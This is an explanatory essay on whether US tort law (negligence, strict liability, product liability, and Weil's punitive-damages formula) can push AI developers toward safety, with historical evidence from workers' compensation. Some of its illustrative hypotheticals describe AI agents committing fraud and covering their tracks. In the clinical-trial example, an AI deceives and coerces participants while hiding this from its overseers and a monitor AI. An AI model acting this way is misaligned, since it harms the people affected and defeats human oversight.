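# Tort liability as a route to AI safety

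## How tort law works and where it falls short for AI catastrophes

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Car accidents, medical malpractice, trespass and injuries from faulty products fall under tort law. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law. Judges have developed most of it case by case, and legislatures can amend it. Tort law applies to new technologies without new legislation because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. That duty already binds frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

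Some legal scholars want tort law to help prevent AI catastrophes as well as compensate victims. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, argues that developers will take enough care only if they expect to pay both for the harm their systems do and for the catastrophes they risk. Others, including Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, think lawsuits should play a supporting role to ex ante regulation, meaning rules, licenses or inspections that apply before any harm is done. The disagreement depends on a few legal doctrines and an economic argument about incentives.

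### How a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance

The plaintiff, the person who sues, usually wants money. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish or deter. American courts reserve them for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensatory damages. Judges decide questions of law, such as whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, while juries decide questions of fact, including the amount of the award. Most viable claims settle before judgment.

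Tort suits come after an injury, but the economic case for liability concerns decisions made before it. When a company sells an AI agent that harms a stranger, the stranger bears a cost that the price doesn't include. Economists call this cost an externality, and liability moves it back to the company. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers who are harmed can take their business elsewhere, but strangers have no such leverage.

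Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, uses the example of a blasting firm in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). The firm can put up a safety barrier for $1,000, which would reduce expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost) by $5,000. If the firm must pay for whatever harm it causes, it buys the barrier. It does not buy a second one that costs another $1,000 and saves only $500, and from society's point of view it should not. The firm makes these choices without being ordered to because it expects to pay for harm, a point Weil (2024) stresses in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Liability therefore influences only managers who see the risk and believe that a court would make them pay for it.

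### Negligence and its narrow question

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is the default rule for accidents. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law awards damages for that kind of injury.

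Most of the difficulty lies in establishing breach. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test for reasonable care requires a defendant to take a precaution if its burden *B* is smaller than *PL*, where *L* is the size of the loss and *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability. Courts rarely apply this test to the decision to do the dangerous thing at all, although in principle they could apply it to any decision. Weil observes that if an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Shavell attributes this to courts lacking the information to judge how much driving, or blasting, is desirable.

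Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases. They would ask whether a company had used well-established safety practices and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend), but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system given how little anyone knew about controlling it. This is a forecast, since courts have only begun to hear suits over general-purpose models, but it is consistent with how they handle other activities.

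Weil gives an example of how hard it could be for victims to recover damages. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent finds that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails and steal the recipients' identities. It also covers its tracks, so a user taking reasonable care would neither prevent nor notice the fraud, and the user is therefore not negligent. To recover damages from the developer, the victims must identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have stopped the fraud. If the developer did all the testing and training that is standard in the industry, the victims may not be able to identify one.

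Ramakrishnan finds another obstacle that arises earlier in a negligence case. Negligence law protects people against physical injury and property damage, but it imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. In his example, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, who under present doctrine recovers nothing from anyone. Two years earlier, he and his co-authors had thought it plausible that a developer would be liable when an agent told to make money hacks into bank accounts. The later article examines the duty more closely, and if it is right, Weil's phishing victims could lose before a court considers how careful the developer was.

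### How carefully, and how much

Much of the economics of tort law rests on a distinction between two ways to reduce danger. A person can be more careful each time (the level of care) or do the dangerous thing less often (the level of activity). In Shavell's example, driving carefully on a rainy night costs the driver $50 in effort and still creates $70 of expected harm to others. The trip costs society $120, so the driver should make it only if it is worth more than that. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing if an accident happens, so he counts only his own $50 and will make a trip worth $60.

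Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm he causes no matter how careful he was, so he has to count the full $120. This also gives him a reason to take precautions that a court would never discover. For example, a judge can find out how fast someone was driving but is unlikely to learn how often he checked his mirrors.

An AI developer's level of activity includes how many powerful systems it trains, how widely it deploys them and whether it waits six months for better safety tools before a release. A court would also struggle to assess most of the precautions taken inside a research laboratory. Negligence leaves gaps in the developer's incentives in both areas. Where victims can protect themselves, it has the advantage of encouraging them to do so, because they expect to bear their own losses, but strangers can do little about the internal design of somebody else's model. Shavell's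 arithmetic also assumes that the driver receives the whole benefit of the trip. Ramakrishnan objects that AI developers capture only part of the good their models do, so charging them for all of the harm could discourage useful releases.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the plaintiff must still prove causation but not fault. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) uses two stock examples, a neighbor who keeps a pet tiger and a contractor whose dynamite sends rubble through the air. Under the Illinois Courts' standard jury instruction, a person who carries on an "ultrahazardous" activity (an older term for "abnormally dangerous"), such as blasting, is liable for the injuries it causes "regardless of the amount of care used."

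Most activities do not qualify. The usual test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow although it does not bind them. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
- it is not in common usage.

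The phishing victims' strict liability claim would fail because they lost money, and section 20 of the *Restatement*, as reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, provides strict liability only for "physical harm". Suppose instead that the agent raised money by locking a hospital's computers for ransom, and a patient died. That harm is physical, so the claim would depend on the two conditions.

Weil has a serious case that risk remains despite reasonable care, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee the behavior of a highly capable model. The requirement that the activity not be in common usage is harder to meet. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which van der Merwe and colleagues give as a reason the doctrine could conceivably apply. But courts read "common" broadly. Driving is common because a large fraction of the community does it, and under the *Restatement* even a single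 gas company's activity can count as common if its pipes run everywhere. Shavell lists fireworks displays, pesticide spraying and the transport of hazardous substances among the activities that courts have found common, though in other cases courts have found some of these uncommon. Much will depend on how a judge describes what the defendant was doing. The activity sounds rare if it is described, roughly as Weil does, as "training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties," but not if it is described as "offering an AI agent to the public." Ramakrishnan expects the rarity argument to weaken further as more developers build models with dangerous capabilities.

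Shavell considers the common-usage condition a mistake because a dangerous activity does not become safer when many people take it up. He found no other country that imposes the condition, but it remains part of the American test. Courts have also generally declined to hold sellers of dangerous objects strictly liable once the objects have left their control. A gun dealer, for example, is not liable under this doctrine for what a customer does with the gun. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers arguably still controls it, which could help the patient's family, but courts are slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities. A legislature could settle the matter by statute.

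### Products liability

Product liability, a separate body of rules, makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. It would help victims of AI only if a model counts as a product, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The rules are also hard to apply when nobody has sold anything, such as when a developer uses a model internally or a thief copies it.

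How strict products liability is depends on the type of defect, though lawyers often describe it simply as strict. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law school textbook chapter, reprints the generally used categories from the 1998 *Restatement*. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. A typical example is a truck that leaves the factory with a faulty bolt. Liability for these defects is strict, so it applies even if the maker took all possible care. The phishing victims could argue that the agent had a manufacturing defect because the developer never intended it to commit fraud. The developer would reply that every copy of the model is identical, so any flaw lies in the design.

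To prove a design defect, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. For the phishing agent, this might be a different training method or a second model that monitors the first. Proving that such a design existed and would have worked is almost the same as proving breach in negligence. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as consumers could legitimately expect, a test that suits the victims better. The last category, inadequate instructions or warnings, would not help them much. The developer could have warned its customers that agents sometimes break the law, but the email recipients would never have seen the warning, and a careful user could not have detected the fraud anyway.

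### The two gaps

One of the two problems Weil sees in existing law is the need to prove fault. In his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he explains that a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and declining to build or deploy the system does not count. If no known technique would have been enough, the developer can cause harm and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks this gap is narrower in the worst cases. When a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he argues, the plaintiff will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, and the main burden is the expense and uncertainty of getting there. His argument is weaker for a novel failure that surprised the whole industry, which is the kind that worries people who study catastrophic risk.

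The other gap is that a defendant can pay only what it has, even if every plaintiff can prove fault. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm but would treat the accident as a $30,000 loss. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay for most of that damage.

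Take a hypothetical AI developer that could pay at most $10 billion, counting its assets and insurance together. A safety measure would lower the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. What the measure is worth depends on the size of the accident:

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm avoided | Expected payment the company avoids |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
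| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

For harms up to $10 billion, the company's interest and the public's are the same. Beyond that, the company's incentive stops growing, and it will never spend more than $100 million on the measure, however large the harm to others. It would gain nothing from a different measure that reduced a trillion-dollar disaster to a $500 billion one.

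Insurance increases the damages a company can pay, but only up to a limit. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil said that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, this covers roughly a thousand deaths. Companies also have little reason to buy all the cover they can get. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses he would never otherwise have paid.

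Weil uses the term "uninsurable risk" for the risk of harm so large that no award covering it could be collected. This includes disasters that would bankrupt the developer, disasters that would leave no working courts, and human extinction. He believes that, under plausible assumptions, most of the expected harm from AI falls into this category.

Strict liability, the obvious remedy for the problem of proof, does not help when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, and it can make matters worse. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the company can pay only $10 billion, and a safety measure that costs $150 million would cut the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, the measure would save the company only $100 million on average, so the company skips it. Under negligence, if a court would consider the measure part of reasonable care,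 a company that skips it faces an average loss of $200 million, while a company that adopts it owes nothing, so the company adopts it. Shavell proved the general result that when defendants cannot pay in full, negligence can induce proper care where strict liability does not. This advantage depends on courts knowing which measures a careful developer would take, and such knowledge is scarce in AI safety. Weil therefore keeps strict liability and proposes charging developers for uninsurable risk before a disaster happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the risk.

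## The theoretical case: Weil's strict liability and punitive damages

Weil first set out his proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he posted in January 2024. The article, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. Weil proposes three changes to the law. Developers would be strictly liable for harms that arise from the unpredictable and uncontrollable properties of advanced AI. They would pay punitive damages, even without malice or recklessness, after a warning shot, meaning a harm small enough to compensate that shows a much larger one was possible. They would also have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their systems.

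Judges could adopt strict liability themselves, and Weil told AXRP that this would be a fairly modest step, though he does not expect it by default. Dropping the malice requirement for punitive damages would be a much bigger change, and only a legislature can require insurance. With a statute, developers would also know the rules before anyone is hurt. But Weil concedes that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue.

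### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Weil thinks training frontier models meets both of the *Restatement*'s conditions for an abnormally dangerous activity. He argues that training them is uncommon because it requires so much computing power, and that reasonable care may not be enough to control the risk. He accepts that extending the doctrine to software would be a substantial innovation, and that judges would first have to believe the risk is real.

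In a forum post against strict liability, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider...*, Cecil Abungu and co-authors reject the comparison of AI with blasting and wild animals. They argue that people had already seen the damage dynamite and tigers do and everyone agreed they were dangerous, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened and experts disagree about whether one is likely. People who blast rock or keep tigers also run the risk mainly for their own benefit, while advanced AI could benefit society. Abungu and co-authors think it unfair to make a developer pay however careful it was, and they put the chance of strict liability being adopted at less than 15 percent. They would keep fault-based liability but make the developer prove it was not at fault, a rule they say already applies to airlines.

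They also wrote that Weil himself thought AI very unlikely to fit the doctrine. Weil replied that they had misread him. He thinks a court that applied past cases mechanically would leave AI out, but that a court that understood the risk accurately should include it, because the doctrine exists for dangers that reasonable care cannot remove.

The lack of a past catastrophe is less of a legal obstacle than Abungu and co-authors suggest. The *Restatement* requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk, which can exist before the first accident. But a judge would have to find that risk while expert witnesses disagreed about it, so the objection is a good reason to expect courts to refuse to impose strict liability. It gives legislatures less reason to refuse. The charge that strict liability is unfair is weaker, because if a careful developer does not pay for the harm it causes, the injured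 stranger bears the loss.

Some advocates have adopted a narrower version. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes applying the rule for ultrahazardous activities to the most powerful systems if they cause catastrophic harm. This would exclude ordinary chatbot accidents. It would also limit strict liability to cases where the developer is least likely to be able to pay, so it would do little about uninsurable risk without something like Weil's punitive damages.

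### What strict liability would discourage

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability mainly because developers capture only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose users ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. The answer will save some of them from an accidental overdose and help others overdose on purpose. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the deliberate overdoses and earn almost nothing from preventing the accidental ones, so it might train the model to refuse such questions far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified. If strict liability covered every misuse, and a model taught programming so well that a novice learned to break into a crypto wallet, the developer would owe the owner the stolen money.

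Weil answers that governments should reward the benefits directly, with grants, prizes or tax credits, and make developers pay for the harms. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. Only a payment tied to specific capabilities in specific circumstances would change the developer's incentive, and legislatures are unlikely to create one. For everyday uses of chatbots, Ramakrishnan has the better argument.

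Weil's proposal avoids part of this problem because it is limited to abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could apply the limit. An ability to design new pathogens would qualify and an ability to send emails quickly would not, but many abilities fall in between. A model that finds flaws in complicated software can help criminals break in, but it can also help the software's owners fix the flaws first. To decide whether that ability is abnormally dangerous, a court would have to weigh its risks against its benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases. A legislature could instead draw a line, as it does with speed limits. A rule confined to something like pathogen design would probably suppress far fewer useful answers than a general one.

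Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's forecast that courts hearing negligence cases would not question the decision to build or release a system. He thinks that releasing a system that still poses a large risk can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for AI developers that had defended a lawsuit by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented their model's dangerous behavior, and he found none. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. These points narrow the gap that Weil describes but don't close it, because a frontier model is useful to millions of people and a jury would find it much harder to conclude that nobody should have released it.

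A plaintiff who proves carelessness must also show that it caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the problem, which Weil thinks may be difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have relaxed the causation requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan would add a "malfunction" rule, under which a jury could infer carelessness from an AI system's egregious behavior alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. If courts adopted this rule, victims in such cases would get much of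 what strict liability offers.

Strict liability could also reward developers for making harm hard to trace. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can run a copy, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. This gives the developer a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release under both strict liability and negligence. A court applying negligence could treat that choice as careless, but under strict liability, carelessness doesn't affect whether the developer owes compensation.

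Weil's strongest reply is that negligence gives developers a reason to adopt established safety practices, while strict liability also gives them a reason to look for better ones. This matters a great deal in a field where the established practices are inadequate. But the incentive weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay, and Weil proposes punitive damages to solve this problem.

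### The punitive damages formula

Economists have long argued that punitive damages should make up for cases in which compensation alone deters too little. If only one victim in a hundred sues, for example, a company that pays only that victim has little reason to be careful. Weil applies the same reasoning to catastrophes after which nobody could sue or collect. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he gives this formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

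S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive award.
- N is the total uninsurable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct, which is the probability of each such catastrophe multiplied by its cost.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
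- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from the humans in charge and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants and causes each of them $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so N is $2 billion. If all the injuries have the same elasticity, each participant receives 1 percent of N, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

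Now suppose that the AI's deception injured only 80 of the participants, and that an ordinary dosing error injured the other 20. Precautions against deception would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the elasticity for the 80 is 0.5. Better dosing checks would not reduce that risk, so the elasticity for the 20 is zero. The average is 0.4. Each of the 80 then receives $20 million × 0.5/0.4, or $25 million, and the 20 receive only their compensation. The developer still pays $2 billion in punitive damages, but all of it is for the kind of failure that could have led to a catastrophe.

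### When warning shots are rare

The calculation so far assumes that the smaller harm was certain to happen. Suppose instead that, at deployment, the $10 million harm had only a 10 percent chance of occurring. The result then depends on whether CT means the harm that actually occurred ($10 million) or the expected harm at deployment (10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million).

| | CT is actual harm | CT is expected harm |
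|---|---|---|
| Total punitive award after a warning shot | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Average payment, if the developer can pay in full | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Average payment, if it can pay only $10 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |

If the court divides by actual harm, the developer expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. Dividing by expected harm restores the right incentive in theory, but it raises the award to $20 billion, and Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at $10 billion. A developer that could pay no more than that would face only half the intended charge, and the shortfall would be larger if the warning shot were less likely.

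Weil's post defines CT as expected harm, but later treats the task as estimating how much compensable harm the system "has actually done." Expected harm fits his purpose better, because he wants developers to pay, on average, for all the risk they create.

The choice also affects a danger Weil acknowledges, that companies might eliminate the small harms without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a developer adds a filter that cuts the chance of the clinical-trial injuries from 10 percent to 5 percent but leaves the $2 billion risk unchanged. If CT is actual harm, the developer's average punitive payment falls by half, to $100 million. If CT is expected harm, the award doubles to $40 billion, so the filter saves the developer nothing in punitive damages, provided it can pay that much. If it can pay only $10 billion, the filter again cuts its average payment in half, from $1 billion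 to $500 million. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes giving heavy weight to elasticity. This directs the award toward the right injuries but does not increase the amount a developer can pay.

It is uncertain how common warning shots will be. Weil expects some from systems that care only about a narrow, short-term goal, as in the clinical trial, and some from systems that try to seize power and fail. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, worried that the most capable systems would either behave well or do serious damage without being caught. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that punitive damages would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

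Compulsory insurance would only partly help. Under Weil's plan, a regulator would decide how much cover a system needs, and the developer could deploy it only after finding an affordable policy or raising enough capital to insure itself. An insurer may be more cautious than a developer that dismisses the risk. But insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, so if warning shots are rare, premiums won't reflect most of the uninsurable risk either. Some states, including California and New York, also restrict insurance against punitive damages, which a statute would have to change.

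### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Weil suggests estimating N from model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that the system was capable of taking it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those were 4 percent and 5 percent, the combined probability would be 0.2 percent, as in the clinical-trial case. Adding up the probabilities for the known routes gives a minimum, because there may be others nobody has considered.

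Experts disagree about such numbers by factors of a thousand or more. If one witness puts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 0.2 percent and another at 0.0002 percent, N is $2 billion by the first estimate and $2 million by the second. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, since developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is too optimistic when awards can exceed a company's wealth. Suppose the true N is $8 billion and juries are equally likely to say $1 billion or $15 billion. They are right on average, but a developer that can pay only $10 billion will pay an average of $5.5 billion, because bankruptcy limits what it pays on the larger award.

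Weil also argues that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large that risk is, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. But the jury could make only limited use of that advantage, because Weil defines N as what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system, using information the developer had or should have had. The failure may show what the developer overlooked, but the jury must not treat the system as more dangerous just because it went wrong. Without the words "should have had", a company could reduce its liability by not testing its models.

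American law would distort the estimate further, because in almost every state, damages for wrongful death leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil points out that the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero if a court applied this rule literally. He doubts that any court would do so, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

### Constitutional limits

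The Supreme Court has held that very large punitive awards violate the Due Process Clause. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW had not told him that his new car had been repainted. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's clinical-trial case, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is 200 to 1. If CT is expected harm and the injuries had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the ratio is 2,000 to 1.

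There is some precedent for considering potential harm when setting punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a serious obstacle for Weil, because nearly all of N is potential harm to people other than the plaintiff. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff.

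Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court, because it would give developers fair notice of what they could owe. But in *Williams* the Court also objected that a defendant cannot properly defend itself against claims by people who are not in court. A legislature might do better to create a separate civil penalty for imposing catastrophic risk, payable to the state. Weil has suggested sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, so this would not change his plan much.

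### Other ways to charge for uninsurable risk

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier proposed "foom liability," named after a slang term for an AI that rapidly improves itself. Hanson's scheme also adds punitive damages to smaller harms, but it sets them with a checklist of features that could lead to an AI killing everyone. Each feature present multiplies the award by a fixed factor. With a factor of 10, the award for an incident with three features would be a thousand times the award for one with none. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replies that many of the features are matters of degree, so juries would still need discretion, and that the checklist tracks the risk only loosely. Hanson's scheme also depends on warning shots as much as Weil's does.

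Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would instead increase the amount that victims can collect. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. Six companies that could pay $10 billion each could then cover up to $60 billion of harm together, and each would have a reason to monitor the others. The simplest version would require the responsible company to exhaust its own money first, so that companies don't rely on their rivals'. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue, but these measure a company's size better than its carefulness. The scheme doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first, but it would not cover disasters that bankrupt the whole industry or leave no courts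 to collect the money.

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to buy government insurance for risks that private insurers cannot carry, paying a fee based on surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. Because they would pay before any harm occurred, the fee could cover even human extinction and would not depend on a smaller harm happening first. But the fee would be hard to set, since it would depend on judging how dangerous a system is before it fails. Weil thinks nobody can yet do this, which is why he opposes a tax on AI risk.

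## The historical record: liability and safety in workplaces, products and nuclear power

Weil's proposal and its rivals assume that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm. Legislatures and courts have often changed who pays for accidents, and economists have measured how deaths, injuries and new products changed afterwards. Liability seems to have saved lives in some industries, but in others it made no clear difference or made accidents more common, often because the people who could most easily have prevented the accidents did not have to pay for them.

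### Reservoirs and dynamite

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and its water burst into old mine shafts underneath and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. Although the mill owner had not been careless himself, the House of Lords made him pay because he had collected on his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

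American courts took a similar approach to blasting, though slowly. In *Hay v. Cohoes Company* (1849), New York's highest court held that a canal company had to pay for the damage when its blasting threw rocks onto a neighbor's house, however careful it had been. In *Booth v. Rome* (1893), the same court refused to apply this rule to damage from vibration, and it did not overrule *Booth* until *Spano v. Perini* (1969). As Weil says, judges could extend strict liability to AI without a statute, but this history suggests they might take decades.

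The cases don't show whether blasting firms became more careful. The evidence on workplace accidents is better, because American states changed their laws at different times and kept records of deaths.

### Deaths at work

Before the 1910s, an injured American worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had also been careless. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with workers' compensation, which Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, calls a form of strict liability. Employers now had to pay for every injury that arose from the job, whoever was at fault, but they owed at most two-thirds of the worker's lost wages.

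Payments still rose sharply under workers' compensation. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings before the new laws, and received between two and eight years' earnings under most of them. Employers recovered some of the cost by paying nonunion workers less.

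Coal mines became deadlier with the higher payments, which reformers had expected to make workplaces safer. Fishback compared death rates in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. Compared with the old negligence rules, the death rate was 28 percent higher under workers' compensation and 20 percent higher under employers' liability laws, which kept negligence suits but weakened employers' defenses. The 20 percent increase amounted to one extra death a year for every 965 miners.

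Fishback and Kantor trace the increase to the way miners worked. Coal companies paid them by the ton, so a miner earned more if he finished loading a car before propping up the roof. Under negligence, a miner hurt in a roof fall would probably get nothing, because the company could blame him for it. Workers' compensation guaranteed him a payment, so he had less to lose by taking risks. Economists call this effect moral hazard. The company could have prevented the extra accidents only by sending supervisors to remote parts of the mine all day, and paying the claims was cheaper.

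Factories and railroads had different results. The economist Chelius studied deaths from machinery in 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that both kinds of law reduced them. Buffum, another economist, reanalyzed the data with more controls and found that workers' compensation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. He also found that a 1906 federal law weakening the railroads' defenses reduced railroad accidents. Factory owners could put guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could check on sixty men in two hours, while a mine supervisor would have needed a day.

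Neither set of results is conclusive. Employers and states may have reported deaths more fully under the new laws, which would make coal mining look more dangerous than it was. Fuller reporting could also have hidden some reduction in machinery deaths.

Evidence from later decades is more favorable to liability. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of workers with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that without workers' compensation, fatality rates would rise by more than 20 percent. Every state had workers' compensation by then, so they had to infer this from differences in benefits. They attributed the effect to insurance premiums, which rise when an employer's safety record worsens.

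The coal-mine result is a weak argument against making AI developers liable to strangers, because strangers cannot become careless about a model they have never used. It is more relevant to business customers, since a company that expects the developer to pay for an AI agent's mistakes has less reason to supervise the agent. Developers who run a model on their own servers are more like factory owners, who can change the equipment and monitor its use.

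The size of the payments may also matter. Fishback describes an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that large damages give companies a strong reason to hire the best lawyers, delay cases and lobby for friendly judges. Workers' compensation paid less per case than a fully successful lawsuit could, so employers had less to gain from fighting it. Weil's punitive damages, which could reach billions of dollars, would give developers far more to gain from fighting. But companies can also influence regulation. Fishback found that large coal companies limited the scope of safety laws and weakened their enforcement.

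### Defective products

Legislatures created workers' compensation, but judges led the change in product law. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck the user in the head. California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a defective product was liable even without proof of negligence, regardless of the terms of its warranty. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) applied a similar rule to anyone in the business of selling a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Most states adopted it. The 1998 *Restatement* returned to a standard close to negligence for design defects.

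In "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell questioned whether product liability is worth its cost. They argued that companies selling widely sold products already have reason to be careful, because buyers avoid dangerous brands and regulators set standards. They added that many victims have insurance and that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate them. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that the few available studies could not show that liability adds nothing to safety. They also argued that Polinsky and Shavell had left out a benefit of lawsuits, which is that they let an injured person hold a wrongdoer to account.

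Polinsky and Shavell's argument is much weaker for AI accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers, because they can't respond by switching to a competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews the economic models and also concludes that liability matters less when the victims are customers.

**Small aircraft.** In 1994, Congress barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Manufacturers had faced claims over planes they had built decades earlier. According to a federal report, the number of suits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

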